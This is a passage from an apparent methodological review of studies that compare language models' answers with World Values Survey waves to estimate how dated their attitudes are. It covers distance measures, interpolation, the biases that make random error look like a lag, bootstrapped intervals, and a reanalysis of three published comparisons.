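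Results can also change when a company updates its model. In an early example from 2023, Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt to ChatGPT gave significantly different results over three months. Differences are easier to see between generations of models. With the same English prompt, similarity to the German public was 0.799 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.847 for GPT-4 and 0.883 for GPT-5. A date estimated from a model's answers applies to the version tested, so a study should give the full version name and the day of the test.

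### Prompting and sampling in own-answer tests

Libovický's 2026 experiments show how much these choices can change the conclusion when models answer for themselves. He put 143 WVS questions to four small open models, which either gave only a number or first explained their reasoning step by step. He also varied whether the software always picked the most probable token (greedy decoding) or sampled from the probable ones.

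He then put every question on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean squared difference between the model's average answers and the American public's. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
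| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For scale, the United States and the United Kingdom were 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran, the most distant pair, were 0.069 apart. Mistral with reasoning was about as close to Americans as some Western publics are to one another when its answers were sampled, but more than twice as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians under greedy decoding. The ranking of the models also changes across the columns, with Qwen closest in the first, Llama in the third, and Mistral in the other two.

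The choice of statistic can also reverse a conclusion. When Llama answered with only a number, sampling improved the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but worsened the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions, from 1.71 to 2.99.

Libovický recommends asking for reasoning first and taking at least 100 samples. About ten of the 25 earlier studies he lists used a single answer per question. He tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models. However, the 70-billion-parameter model that Saha and colleagues tested was still sensitive to rewording.

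Libovický also looked at how answers to different questions go together. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, across respondents for the survey and across conversations for the models, and measured how far apart the two sets were. Human populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure, while the models differed from people by about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral was 1.62 from the population whose average answers it matched most closely. Its answers were more strongly correlated than those of real people, as if each conversation were with someone whose ideology was very consistent.

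Stated distributions cannot reveal this problem because the model gives percentages for one question at a time. Its estimates could match the public of 2012 on every question without showing which combinations of opinions people held.

### Why correlations above 0.96 do not make a date stable

Liu and colleagues tested their prompts by shuffling the answer options, cutting the number of format examples from five to three and changing the percentages in those examples. They report correlations of at least 0.966 between the original and altered versions for every model and change. GPT-5 had the highest correlations, all above 0.996. Daryani and colleagues describe these figures as correlations between the distributions themselves, and cite them as evidence that stated distributions are relatively insensitive to wording.

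The correlations are between similarity scores. For each version of the prompt, Liu and colleagues calculated how similar the model was to each country, then checked whether the same countries scored high and low under both versions. The result shows that a model close to the United States and far from Egypt under one prompt stays that way under another. The shuffled questions came from wave 7, and the result does not compare waves.

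Results from the two prompts can correlate highly across countries even if the nearest wave changes in every country. In a hypothetical example, changing the prompt leaves each country's similarity to wave 6 the same but lowers its similarity to wave 7 by 0.02. If wave 7 was nearest by less than 0.02 in every country, wave 6 becomes nearest in all of them.

| Country | Wave 6, both prompts | Wave 7, original prompt | Wave 7, altered prompt | Nearest wave |
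|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Changes from 7 to 6 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | Changes from 7 to 6 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | Changes from 7 to 6 |

The two columns for wave 7 have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the date has changed for every country, because correlation ignores a shift that affects all countries equally. Real differences between countries also make high correlations easy to get. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.786 for Egypt to 0.897 for the United States, and a prompt would have to change the scores a great deal to reorder countries that far apart. Differences between neighbouring waves can be much smaller. On the map that Daryani and colleagues used, the undated estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 were on average 0.180 units from each country's latest wave and 0.184 from the one before.

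The direct test of the prompt's effect is to repeat the whole match with each version of the prompt and report how often the nearest wave stays the same, by country or by question. Averaging several answers to one prompt, as Daryani and colleagues did, reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove any bias from the wording, because every run shares it.

### Whether survey answers predict open-ended answers

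People usually ask chatbots for advice, explanations and drafts, and rarely ask them to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. Even if a model's survey answers resemble those people gave in 2006, the evidence so far gives little reason to assume that its longer answers will too.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values in short and long answers from five families of small open models. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each action was linked to a set of values, such as honesty or privacy. Nair and Wang then estimated the strength of each value with a rating system designed for team games, in which a value gains points when the model picks an action linked to it.

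For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and those that tended to appear earlier counted as stronger. The correlation between the two measures was weak, and training after pretraining improved it only modestly. Even long answers of different lengths often gave different results, and the differences were generally larger for questions on public issues such as crime and automation than for everyday dilemmas.

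These results probably overstate the gap somewhat. Both measures are noisy, which lowers any correlation between them, and one model gave inconsistent rankings even when it answered the same long-form question repeatedly. The set-up was also artificial, since ordinary users don't ask for arguments ranked by preference. The results show that two ways of asking about values can disagree, but they don't show that survey answers fail to predict normal use.

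Ma and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models answered political questions differently depending on whether they had to pick an option or could reply freely. Libovický's 2026 comparison is also relevant, because explaining a view before giving a number is closer to ordinary conversation. With sampling, explaining first brought Mistral closer to the American public but took EuroLLM further away, from 0.059 to 0.125. No simple correction would turn one kind of answer into the other. Libovický also warns that a model might endorse a value in a survey but write texts that reflect different ones, and says he knows of no method that addresses this.

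Researchers could test part of the problem with existing tools. They could ask a model for advice on a subject that a survey has covered for decades, such as whether a mother of young children should take a full-time job. A second model could then place each reply on the survey's answer scale, as several studies reviewed by Ma and colleagues do with free text. With enough replies, the researchers could compare the distribution with each survey wave and see whether it gives the same date as the model's direct answers. People would need to check a sample of the classifications, because the second model's own idea of what counts as a traditional or modern view may be dated.

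## Measuring distance and naming a year

A researcher can measure how far a model's answers are from the public's answers to the same questions in each survey wave, then convert those distances into a year. The choice of distance measure can change which wave is nearest. The usual conversion also tends to make models look out of date even when they are not.

### Distance on a single question

Liu and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both use the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, counting how many people move and how many steps along the scale each one goes. For a question with K evenly spaced options, let F(j) be the share of answers at option j or below. The normalised distance between the model's answers P and a wave's answers G is then:

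W(P, G) = [ |F_P(1) − F_G(1)| + … + |F_P(K−1) − F_G(K−1)| ] / (K − 1)

Dividing by K − 1, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, keeps the result between 0 and 1. On a four-option scale, if the model's answers match the wave's except that 10% are one step higher, the distance is 0.10 × 1/3, or about 0.033. If that 10% are three steps higher, at the opposite end of the scale, the distance is 0.10.

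Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because most survey options have an order. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". A measure that ignores order treats both models as equally wrong.

Ignoring the order of the answer options can also change the year a model is matched to. The next table illustrates this with invented percentages. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets of answers to match, regardless of how far each answer moves.

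| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Wasserstein | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | | |
| Older wave | 42 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Newer wave | 22 | 30 | 20 | 28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The older wave is nearest on the Wasserstein distance because its answers differ from the model's only by shifts to a neighbouring option. The newer wave is nearest on total variation because fewer of its answers differ, although those that do are at opposite ends of the scale. Liu and colleagues compared their Wasserstein-based score with two other measures and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the model and the measure. As with their prompt tests, correlations of that size do not guarantee that the same wave stays nearest when the measure changes.

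Some answers, such as refusals, don't fit on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and compare them separately. When the last option is a hedge, such as "about the same", they give it the average value of the other options. Without that correction, a rise in the number of undecided people would look like a swing to one extreme. Saha and colleagues drop "don't know" answers and rescale the rest to 100%.

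### From one question to many

Liu and colleagues combine questions with the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced. For a set of n questions, it is:

A = (1/n) × Σ [1 − W(P, G)]

The score is 1 minus the average distance. For example, GPT-5's average score of 0.862 against the countries in wave 7 means an average distance of 0.138 per question. To compare waves, Liu and colleagues calculate the score for each selected country in each wave, average the scores across countries, and look for the wave with the highest average.

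An average like this gives more influence to questions with few options. If 10% of people move one step, the distance is 0.10 on a yes-or-no question, 0.033 on a four-option question and 0.011 on a ten-point scale. The wave 7 questions that Liu and colleagues use include yes-or-no questions about God, heaven and hell alongside ten-point scales on democracy, so religion could affect the average more than its share of the questions suggests. A researcher can check this by estimating the model's year separately from questions with two, four and ten options.

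### Distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map

Daryani and colleagues combine each country's answers in a given wave into a point with two coordinates, do the same for the model's estimate, and measure the distance between the points. The thirteen components are listed below with their means and standard deviations across all survey respondents in the pooled data.

| Component | What raises the score | Mean | Standard deviation |
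|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to secular-rational** | | | |
| Importance of God, 1–10 | Less important | 7.67 | 3.06 |
| Children should learn independence | More people name it | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Children should learn determination | More people name it | 0.365 | 0.482 |
| Children should learn religious faith | Fewer people name it | 0.410 | 0.492 |
| Children should learn obedience | Fewer people name it | 0.379 | 0.485 |
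| Abortion justifiable, 1–10 | More justifiable | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| National pride, 1–4 | Less pride | 1.55 | 0.735 |
| More respect for authority, 1–3 | Less welcome | 1.55 | 0.731 |
| **Survival to self-expression** | | | |
| Post-materialism index, 1–3 | More post-materialist | 1.78 | 0.623 |
| Happiness, 1–4 | Happier | 1.89 | 0.727 |
| Homosexuality justifiable, 1–10 | More justifiable | 3.58 | 3.21 |
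| Signing a petition, 1–3 | More willing | 2.20 | 0.814 |
| Trust in other people, 1–2 | More trust | 1.72 | 0.447 |

To put ten-point scales and percentages in the same units, the researcher takes the country's average on each component, subtracts the overall mean and divides by the standard deviation. The researcher reverses the sign of any component on which a lower number means a more secular or self-expressive answer. The coordinate on each axis is the plain average of its components. If a country averages 4.63 on abortion, its standardised value is (4.63 − 3.23) / 2.81, or about 0.50, which adds about 0.06 to an average of eight components.

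The model's answers go through the same calculation. On a ten-point question, the model's stated percentages give an average answer. For the qualities children should learn, the stated percentage is the value. The post-materialism index is 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether none, one or both of a person's two chosen national goals are post-materialist, such as protecting freedom of speech. The model's probabilities for the pairs of goals give its average on this index.

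Inglehart and Welzel's map is based on factor analysis, which estimates how strongly each question relates to an underlying dimension. Daryani and colleagues instead give every component equal weight so that they can score people and models the same way. With equal weighting, each component counts for more when others are missing. Iraq has only three of the five components on the second axis, so trust makes up a third of its score on that axis, compared with a fifth for most other countries.

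The distance between the model and a wave is the ordinary straight-line distance on the map:

d = √[(x_model − x_wave)² + (y_model − y_wave)²]

A model that is 0.12 units off on one axis and 0.16 on the other is therefore 0.20 units away.

Because each coordinate is an average of averages, different answers can produce the same point. On a four-option question, a public split evenly between the two extremes has the same average as one split evenly between the two middle options. The difference between them doesn't show on the map, but their Wasserstein distance is 0.33. Errors on different questions can also cancel out. A model whose answers for a country are too secular on God and too traditional on abortion may reproduce the country's 2006 position exactly without matching its 2006 answers to either question.

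A model can also be far from a country's whole path across the map, which makes it hard to tell which of the country's waves is closest. Suppose the two latest waves are 0.10 units apart and the model is 0.20 units from the latest one, at right angles to the path. Its distance from the earlier wave is √(0.20² + 0.10²), or 0.224. The country's values moved by 0.10, but the model's distances from the two waves differ by only 0.024, which a small error could reverse. Distances of about 0.20 are common, since the four models' average distances from the latest wave ranged from 0.153 to 0.238.

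### From the nearest wave to a year

The next example uses invented numbers to show how to work out a date from distances. Two models estimate the answers to a four-option question that interviewers asked in 2006, 2012 and 2018.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average answer | Distance from model A | Distance from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
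| 2012 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 2.25 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 2018 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 2.50 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Model A | 24 | 30 | 28 | 18 | 2.40 | | |
| Model B | 12 | 30 | 34 | 24 | 2.70 | | |

The comparison between model A and the 2018 public uses running totals of the answer shares, starting from the left. Over the first three options, the totals are 24%, 54% and 82% for the model and 20%, 50% and 80% for the public. The gaps are 4, 4 and 2 points, which average 3.3 points, a distance of 0.033. This is the smallest of the three distances, so the nearest wave is 2018 and the lag is zero.

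Interpolation gives a finer date. It assumes that opinion changed steadily between two waves and finds the mixture of the two that best fits the model's answers. Model A's answers are exactly 40% of the 2012 distribution plus 60% of the 2018 distribution, which puts them 60% of the way through those six years, at about 2015.6. Its lag is therefore zero when dated by the nearest wave and 2.4 years when dated by interpolation.

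Real answers rarely fit a mixture exactly, so the researcher picks the closest one. The researcher should report its distance along with the date, because some year will always be nearest even if none is close. Saha and colleagues compared Llama-3.3-70B with countries that had two years of data on a question, and found a median distance of 0.079 from the nearer year. They class a distance of that size as a moderate change in public opinion, so the model was often about as far from its best match as the survey years were from each other.

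Where a country had five years of data, the median fell to 0.053. A model has more chances of landing near one of the years when there are more of them, so a close match is weaker evidence. Saha and colleagues allowed for this when they removed the quarter of cases that each model fitted worst, by ranking each case only against others with the same number of years. They also accepted a close fit to any year, so their filter does not favour the newest wave, unlike selecting countries by their wave 7 score.

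Waves need actual dates because countries were surveyed in different years. In the sample that Daryani and colleagues used, most wave 7 interviews took place in 2017 in Argentina and in 2023 in India, so a model that matches wave 7 in both countries matches opinion from different years. The gaps between waves also differ. Moving back one available wave means four years in Argentina, from 2017 to 2013, but 14 years in Canada, from 2020 to 2006, so Daryani and colleagues report lags in waves as well as in years. Interpolating across Canada's gap is also riskier because no survey in between shows whether opinion changed steadily.

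### Dates after the last wave

Model B is also nearest to 2018, but its answers are further in the direction that public opinion was moving. The public's average answer rose by 0.25 between 2012 and 2018, and model B's is another 0.20 higher. At the same rate, the public would take 4.8 more years to reach model B's average, which gives a date of about 2022.8.

This date assumes that the trend continued after 2018, which nobody has observed. Opinion may have changed more slowly since then, or it may have reversed, as it did at some point in the six countries. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. The share choosing option 1 fell by ten points in six years, so at that rate it would reach zero in 2030.

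A model can also overshoot for reasons unrelated to time. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries further towards self-expression than the latest surveys did. Extending the trend past those surveys could assign a model a future year because of this general bias.

Sampling error also grows quickly. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents per wave, the 95% margin is about ±1.1 years for model A's interpolated date and ±3.0 years for model B's extrapolated date. These margins cover only the survey's sampling error, and model B's assumes that the trend continued. It is usually safer to say that model B's attitudes are beyond those of the 2018 public than to give them a year.

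### Why random errors look like a lag

The lag to the nearest wave cannot be negative, because no wave is later than the newest one. An error that pushes a model's answers towards the past can produce a lag of six or twelve years, but an equal error in the other direction leaves the lag at zero. Averaging does not cancel these errors out, so even a model with no tendency to be out of date will have a positive average lag.

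Including an older wave can make a model look more outdated even though its answers have not changed. Choosing a wave uniformly at random shows how large this effect can be. With waves in 2006, 2012 and 2018, the possible lags are 12, 6 and 0 years, and their average is 6. Adding a wave from 2000 raises the average to 9. In general, for k waves that are g years apart, the average lag is g(k − 1)/2 years.

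A more realistic case is a model that is up to date on average but makes errors. Suppose its positions along the trend are normally distributed around the newest wave, and the waves are six years apart. The next table gives the results for different sizes of error, each expressed relative to the change in opinion between consecutive waves.

| Standard deviation of the error | Newest wave is nearest | Average lag, three waves | Average lag, four waves |
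|---|---|---|---|
| Half the change between waves | 84% | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| Equal to the change | 69% | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Twice the change | 60% | 3.8 years | 4.4 years |

Errors this large are plausible because rewording the instruction moved Llama's answers about as far as opinion typically changed between the oldest and newest surveys.

Of the 36 countries that Daryani and colleagues dated, 14 have four survey waves and 22 have three. Picking a wave at random would select the newest one 30% of the time and give an average lag of 1.2 waves. For 28 of these countries, the average lag from random picking was also calculated in years, and it is 8.3. The four models' reported lags of 4.5 to 7.0 years are shorter, but random error could still account for part of them.

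The confidence intervals for those lags all exclude zero, which is much weaker evidence than it seems. Daryani and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing 36 countries at random from the original 36, with repeats allowed. If four countries match an older wave, only 1.4% of draws will leave out all four. All the other draws have a positive average lag, so the 95% interval excludes zero. Four mismatches out of 36 could easily be due to error.

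A better test is to simulate an up-to-date model. The researcher can take the public's answers from the newest wave, add errors about as large as the changes caused by rewording the prompt, and date the result the same way. Repeating this many times shows how much lag to expect from error alone. A real model is behind only if its lag is clearly longer than that.

The share of matches with the newest wave also needs to be compared with chance. Saha and colleagues calculated that if every available year were equally likely, the newest would be nearest in 50% of cases with two years of data and about 31% of cases with three or more.

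Equal chances are only a rough guide, because average answers beyond the range of the waves also match the first or last wave. In the worked example, a model whose answers follow the trend is nearest to 2012 only if its average answer is between 2.125 and 2.375. A higher average matches 2018 and a lower one matches 2006. A model with large errors in both directions will therefore match the oldest and newest waves more often than equal chances suggest.

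### Averaging distances or counting matches

With several countries or questions, a researcher can average the distances for each wave and choose the wave with the smallest average, or find the nearest wave for each country and choose the one that is nearest most often. These methods can give different answers, as in this invented example.

| Country | Distance from older wave | Distance from newest wave | Nearest |
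|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | Older |
| B | 0.14 | 0.16 | Older |
| C | 0.30 | 0.17 | Newest |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.15 | Newest |

The newest wave has the smaller average distance because it fits country C much better, but the older wave has the higher count because it fits the other two countries slightly better. Counting countries treats a difference of 0.001 the same as one of 0.13, while an average can depend mostly on a few countries where opinion changed a lot.

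Daryani and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8's average distance was smallest for the most recent wave, but that wave was nearest in only 13 of 36 countries. Liu and colleagues report only averages, while Saha and colleagues count matches for each question in each country. Their results could therefore differ even if they had tested the same model on the same data.

In the results from Daryani and colleagues, the average for the oldest wave covers only the 14 countries with a fourth wave, so it describes a different set of countries than the other averages do. Repeating the comparison for those 14 alone would show whether this affected the results.

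A third option avoids most of the one-sided error in the lag. For each question or country, the researcher finds the model's position along the trend, allowing it to fall before the first wave or after the last, and then averages the positions so that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The individual positions still rely on extending trends. They also become unstable where opinion hardly changed, because the calculation divides by that change, so a median is safer than a mean.

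### Putting an interval on a date

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, shows how much a date depends on the particular data behind it. The researcher chooses what to resample based on the claim being made, draws a new sample from the original one with repeats allowed, and runs the whole dating procedure again. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates form the interval.

| Claim about the date | What to resample |
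|---|---|
| For one country, on these particular questions | Respondents within each wave |
| For one country, on questions of this kind | Respondents and questions |
| For countries of this kind, on questions of this kind | Countries and questions |

The researcher should resample whole countries and whole questions, just as they resample whole respondents. When they draw a country, they should include all of its waves, and when they draw a question, they should include its answers from every country and wave. Otherwise, the new samples would separate correlated errors.

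For the average lag, Daryani and colleagues resampled only countries. Differences between countries include the surveys' sampling error, so for an average, resampling countries accounts for both country variation and sampling error. It does not account for the choice of questions, because every country's position comes from the same short list. If a model's answers about religion are wrong for every country, resampling countries will not show how much that error affects the date. A simple check is to leave out one component at a time and repeat the match, since there are only thirteen.

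Saha and colleagues resampled their pairs of survey years 1,000 times to compute intervals for the model's accuracy and for the effect of naming a year. This treats the pairs as independent, but each question appears in about 25 of them on average. A model that misinterprets a question may get it wrong in many countries at once, so these intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling whole questions and whole countries would account for this.

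An interval in years works well for an interpolated date but poorly for a nearest wave, which can only jump from one wave to another. For a nearest wave, the share of new samples in which each wave is nearest is clearer. In the worked example, with 1,000 respondents per wave, 2018 would remain model A's nearest wave in roughly 85% of the new samples, and 2012 would be nearest in nearly all the rest.

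Comparisons between waves should use each country's difference in distance. Liu and colleagues plot each wave's average alignment score with a band showing the standard deviation. The bands for two waves can overlap heavily even if the newer wave fits better in every country. Subtracting one wave's score from the other's within each country, then resampling those differences, directly tests whether the newer wave fits better.

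Distances are harder to put an interval on, because sampling error tends to make small distances larger. When Saha and colleagues simulated pairs of surveys with 500 respondents each and no change in opinion, the typical distance between them was still 0.016. Resampling adds more of this error, so the new distances tend to be larger than the original one. Resampling also doesn't remove the one-sided error in the lag, because every new sample goes through the same procedure. An estimated lag of five years can therefore have a narrow interval and still be too high.

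## What the published comparisons found

The three comparisons reached different conclusions, but comparing their results with what chance would produce removes much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues concluded that models come closest to the latest wave of the WVS. Daryani and colleagues found that models lag behind it by 4.5 to 7.0 years on average, and Saha and colleagues found that an earlier survey year was the closest match more than half the time. All of these results come from undated prompts. The two 2026 studies also used dated prompts, which test whether a model's estimates change when public opinion did.

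### The latest wave fits best in a few selected countries

Liu and colleagues found a higher average alignment score for wave 7 than for waves 5 and 6, though they show this only in charts and don't give numbers for each wave. The scores also varied least between countries in wave 7, which they took as a sign that models cover recent opinion better.

Each average rests on the few countries where the model's wave 7 score was within 0.02 of the benchmark.

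| Country or region | Models whose average includes it |
|---|---|
| Australia, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Llama3, Qwen2.5 |
| Japan | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, Llama3, Qwen2.5 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Qwen2.5 |
| Uruguay | GPT-4, GPT-5, Qwen2.5 |
| South Korea | GPT-5, Qwen2.5 |
| Hong Kong | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 |
| Argentina, Taiwan | GPT-5 |

That makes eleven countries and regions, with none in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East. All eleven took part in all three waves, according to the coverage list in Daryani and colleagues, so changes in the averages aren't caused by countries joining or leaving. The choice of countries could still make the averages favour wave 7, as an invented example shows. In this example, the benchmark is 0.89 for every country.

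| Country | Wave 6 score | Wave 7 score | Gap to benchmark in wave 7 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.01 | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.01 | Yes |
| C | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.04 | No |
| D | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.04 | No |
| Average of all four | 0.865 | 0.865 | | |
| Average of those kept | 0.855 | 0.880 | | |

The model fits both waves equally well across the four countries. The filter keeps only the two countries where wave 7 happened to fit better, so the filtered result favors wave 7 by 0.025.

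The effect is smaller but still present with less extreme numbers. Suppose a model's scores fall 0.04 short of the benchmark on average, the shortfall varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each wave adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.015. About a fifth of countries would pass the filter. In those countries, the model would seem to fit wave 7 better by about 0.012, even though it fits the two waves equally well overall. The shortfall would also vary only half as much between those countries in wave 7 as in wave 6, so the filter could also explain the narrower spread that Liu and colleagues found.

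The filter also has an upper limit, which drops countries where the model beats the benchmark by 0.02 or more. DeepSeek-R1 beat the benchmark for some rich countries, but the models scored below it in most countries, so the lower limit probably matters more.

Repeating the comparison on all countries would test whether wave 7 still fits best without this selection. According to the same coverage list, 29 countries took part in all three waves, compared with the six behind GPT-5's result. If wave 7 still led across all 29, which include countries the models fit badly, such as Egypt, the case that the models' attitudes are up to date would be much stronger. If the lead disappeared, the filter probably created it. Researchers who want to leave out badly fitted countries could select on the average score over all three waves, which gives no wave an advantage.

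### On the map, two models do little better than a random choice of wave

Daryani and colleagues also found that, on average across the 36 countries they dated, every model's undated estimate was closer to the newest wave than to any older one. The previous wave was farther away by 0.040 map units for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.031 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.028 for GPT-5.5, but by only 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.8.

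The results look less favourable when each country is matched to its own nearest wave. The last row of the table repeats the earlier calculation for a random choice of wave and is not from the paper. For the lag in years, that calculation covers 28 of the 36 countries.

| | Newest wave is nearest | Average lag in years (95% interval) | Average lag in waves (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20 of 36 (56%) | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) | 0.67 (0.39 to 0.94) |
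| Qwen3.6-Plus | 21 of 36 (58%) | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) | 0.69 (0.39 to 1.03) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 36 (42%) | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) | 0.89 (0.61 to 1.19) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 of 36 (36%) | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.25) |
| Random choice of wave | 10.8 of 36 (30%) | 8.3 | 1.19 |

The random lag in years comes from the fieldwork dates. Interviewers in Argentina worked mainly in 1999, 2006, 2013 and 2017, so the four lags are 18, 11, 4 and 0 years, and a random choice gives 8.25 on average. The average is 5.3 years for Brazil and Thailand, where the waves are close together, and 12.5 for India, where the latest survey came eleven years after the previous one.

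The intervals around Claude's lag include the lag expected from picking waves at random, whether measured in years or in waves. Random picks would also make the newest wave the nearest in 13 or more countries about 27% of the time. The seven-year lag is therefore poor evidence that Claude describes countries as they were seven years before the latest survey, since an estimate with almost no information about the wave could produce the same result.

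GPT-5.5's result is borderline, since 15 or more matches would occur by chance about 9% of the time. For Gemini and Qwen, the corresponding probability is roughly 0.1% or less. These probabilities are probably too low because they assume that countries are independent, whereas a model is likely to make similar errors about neighbouring countries.

In countries where a model was closest to an older wave, that wave was on average 10 to 11 years older than the newest one, for all four models. (This average is each model's total lag divided by the number of such countries.) The models therefore differ mainly in how often they match an older wave.

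Qwen had the most matches with the newest wave, but its estimates were the least accurate, averaging 0.238 units from the latest survey compared with 0.153 for Gemini. Qwen placed countries 0.067 units too far towards secular values and 0.118 units too far towards self-expression. Most countries moved in those two directions over the period, so an estimate that overshoots on both axes will often land beyond the newest wave and count as a match with it. Some of Qwen's matches may come from this bias.

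Gemini's result is more convincing because the model had no measurable bias on the self-expression axis and placed countries slightly too far towards traditional values, which would tend to favour older waves.

Claude's estimates instead understated the differences between countries, which were only 65% as large on the traditional–secular axis as in the surveys. When a model places a secular country too close to the middle of the map, its estimate can resemble the country's survey results from an earlier decade, even if the model has no outdated information about the country.

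### On single questions, there is a slight lean towards the newest year

Saha and colleagues matched undated estimates to survey years one question and one country at a time. The newest available year was nearest in 45.8% to 47.7% of cases, depending on the model. The oldest was nearest in about 37%, and a year in between in about 16%.

Undated estimates often resemble earlier attitudes, as the paper concludes, but in its comparison using Llama-3.3-70B, choosing a year at random would pick an earlier one even more often.

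| Survey years available | Nearest year | Llama-3.3-70B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Oldest | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| Two | Newest | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | Oldest | 29.1% | 30.9% |
| Three or more | In between | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| Three or more | Newest | 36.3% | 30.9% |

Combining the two groups in the proportions implied by the published figures gives a random baseline of about 41% for the newest year. The baseline should be nearly the same for the other five models, because the filter for poor fits kept the same share of cases in each group. All six models therefore matched the newest year about five to seven percentage points more often than chance, which is a small lean towards recent opinion.

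The six models gave very similar results. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, matched the newest year in 45.9% of cases, and the older GPT-4o did so in 47.3%. Llama's share stayed between 45.6% and 46.9% whether the researchers kept all the cases or only the half or three quarters with the best estimates. If poor estimates had obscured a clear match with the present, removing them should have raised the share.

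These figures include questions on which opinion hardly changed, and the paper does not give separate results for questions with large changes. Those results would be more useful, because an up-to-date model would match the newest year far more often on such questions.

### Naming a year moves the estimates too little

When a prompt names no year, matching the model's estimate to a survey wave shows which year the estimate resembles, but not whether the model would give a different estimate for another year. If its estimates for 1999 and 2022 are nearly the same, the closest wave may reflect the model's general picture of the country more than any particular time.

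Daryani and colleagues named the country and the year of each survey, then compared how far the model's estimates and the country itself moved across the map. In the table, 1 means the estimates moved the full distance that the country moved between the first and last surveys. The last column covers the timing of the movement.

| | Distance covered, ten countries with straight paths | Distance covered, all 36 | Timing score (95% interval) |
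|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.123 (0.047 to 0.203) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.085 (0.001 to 0.173) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.049 (−0.019 to 0.114) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.003 (−0.051 to 0.064) |

The ten countries, which include Germany, Turkey, Brazil and Taiwan, give the clearest measure. Elsewhere, a country's path may bend back on itself, leaving its first and last positions close together. Even a small movement by the model then looks large. In the ten countries, every model covered significantly less than the full distance.

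The models also showed movement in countries that had barely changed. The median change for Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus was 0.097 units, while the models moved them by 0.113 to 0.170. With only four countries, this is only weak evidence that the movement partly reflects a general tendency to show change.

In 83% to 92% of countries, the model's estimates moved in roughly the right direction, meaning less than 90 degrees from the real movement. But most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by predicting that shift for every country.

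The timing score tests whether a model's values shift in the same periods as a country's. If a country's values changed mainly between 2005 and 2012, a model that has learned this should show most of its movement between those two years. Daryani and colleagues measured how well the direction of each of the model's steps matched that of the country's step over the same years, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then shuffled the model's steps among the periods and measured again. The score is the drop in agreement after shuffling, so it is zero for a model that only follows the general trend.

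Gemini's agreement averaged 0.404 in the right order and 0.281 after shuffling, so about 70% of it had nothing to do with when the changes happened. Claude's score is barely above zero, and GPT-5.5's and Qwen's can't be distinguished from zero.

The test is weak for countries with three surveys because they have only two steps to swap. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the scores rose to 0.204 for Gemini, 0.158 for Claude and 0.101 for GPT-5.5, all significantly above zero, while Qwen's stayed near zero. When the nine countries with missing questions were left out instead, only Gemini's score was significant. Countries moved the farthest in the table under Qwen, but there was no sign that they moved at the right time.

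Reversals are a harder test, because a model cannot get them right by following the general trend. Daryani and colleagues checked the six countries whose paths turned back, which gave 24 combinations of country and model. They counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's estimates turned by at least 120 degrees at the correct survey wave and moved at least half as far around the turn as the country did.

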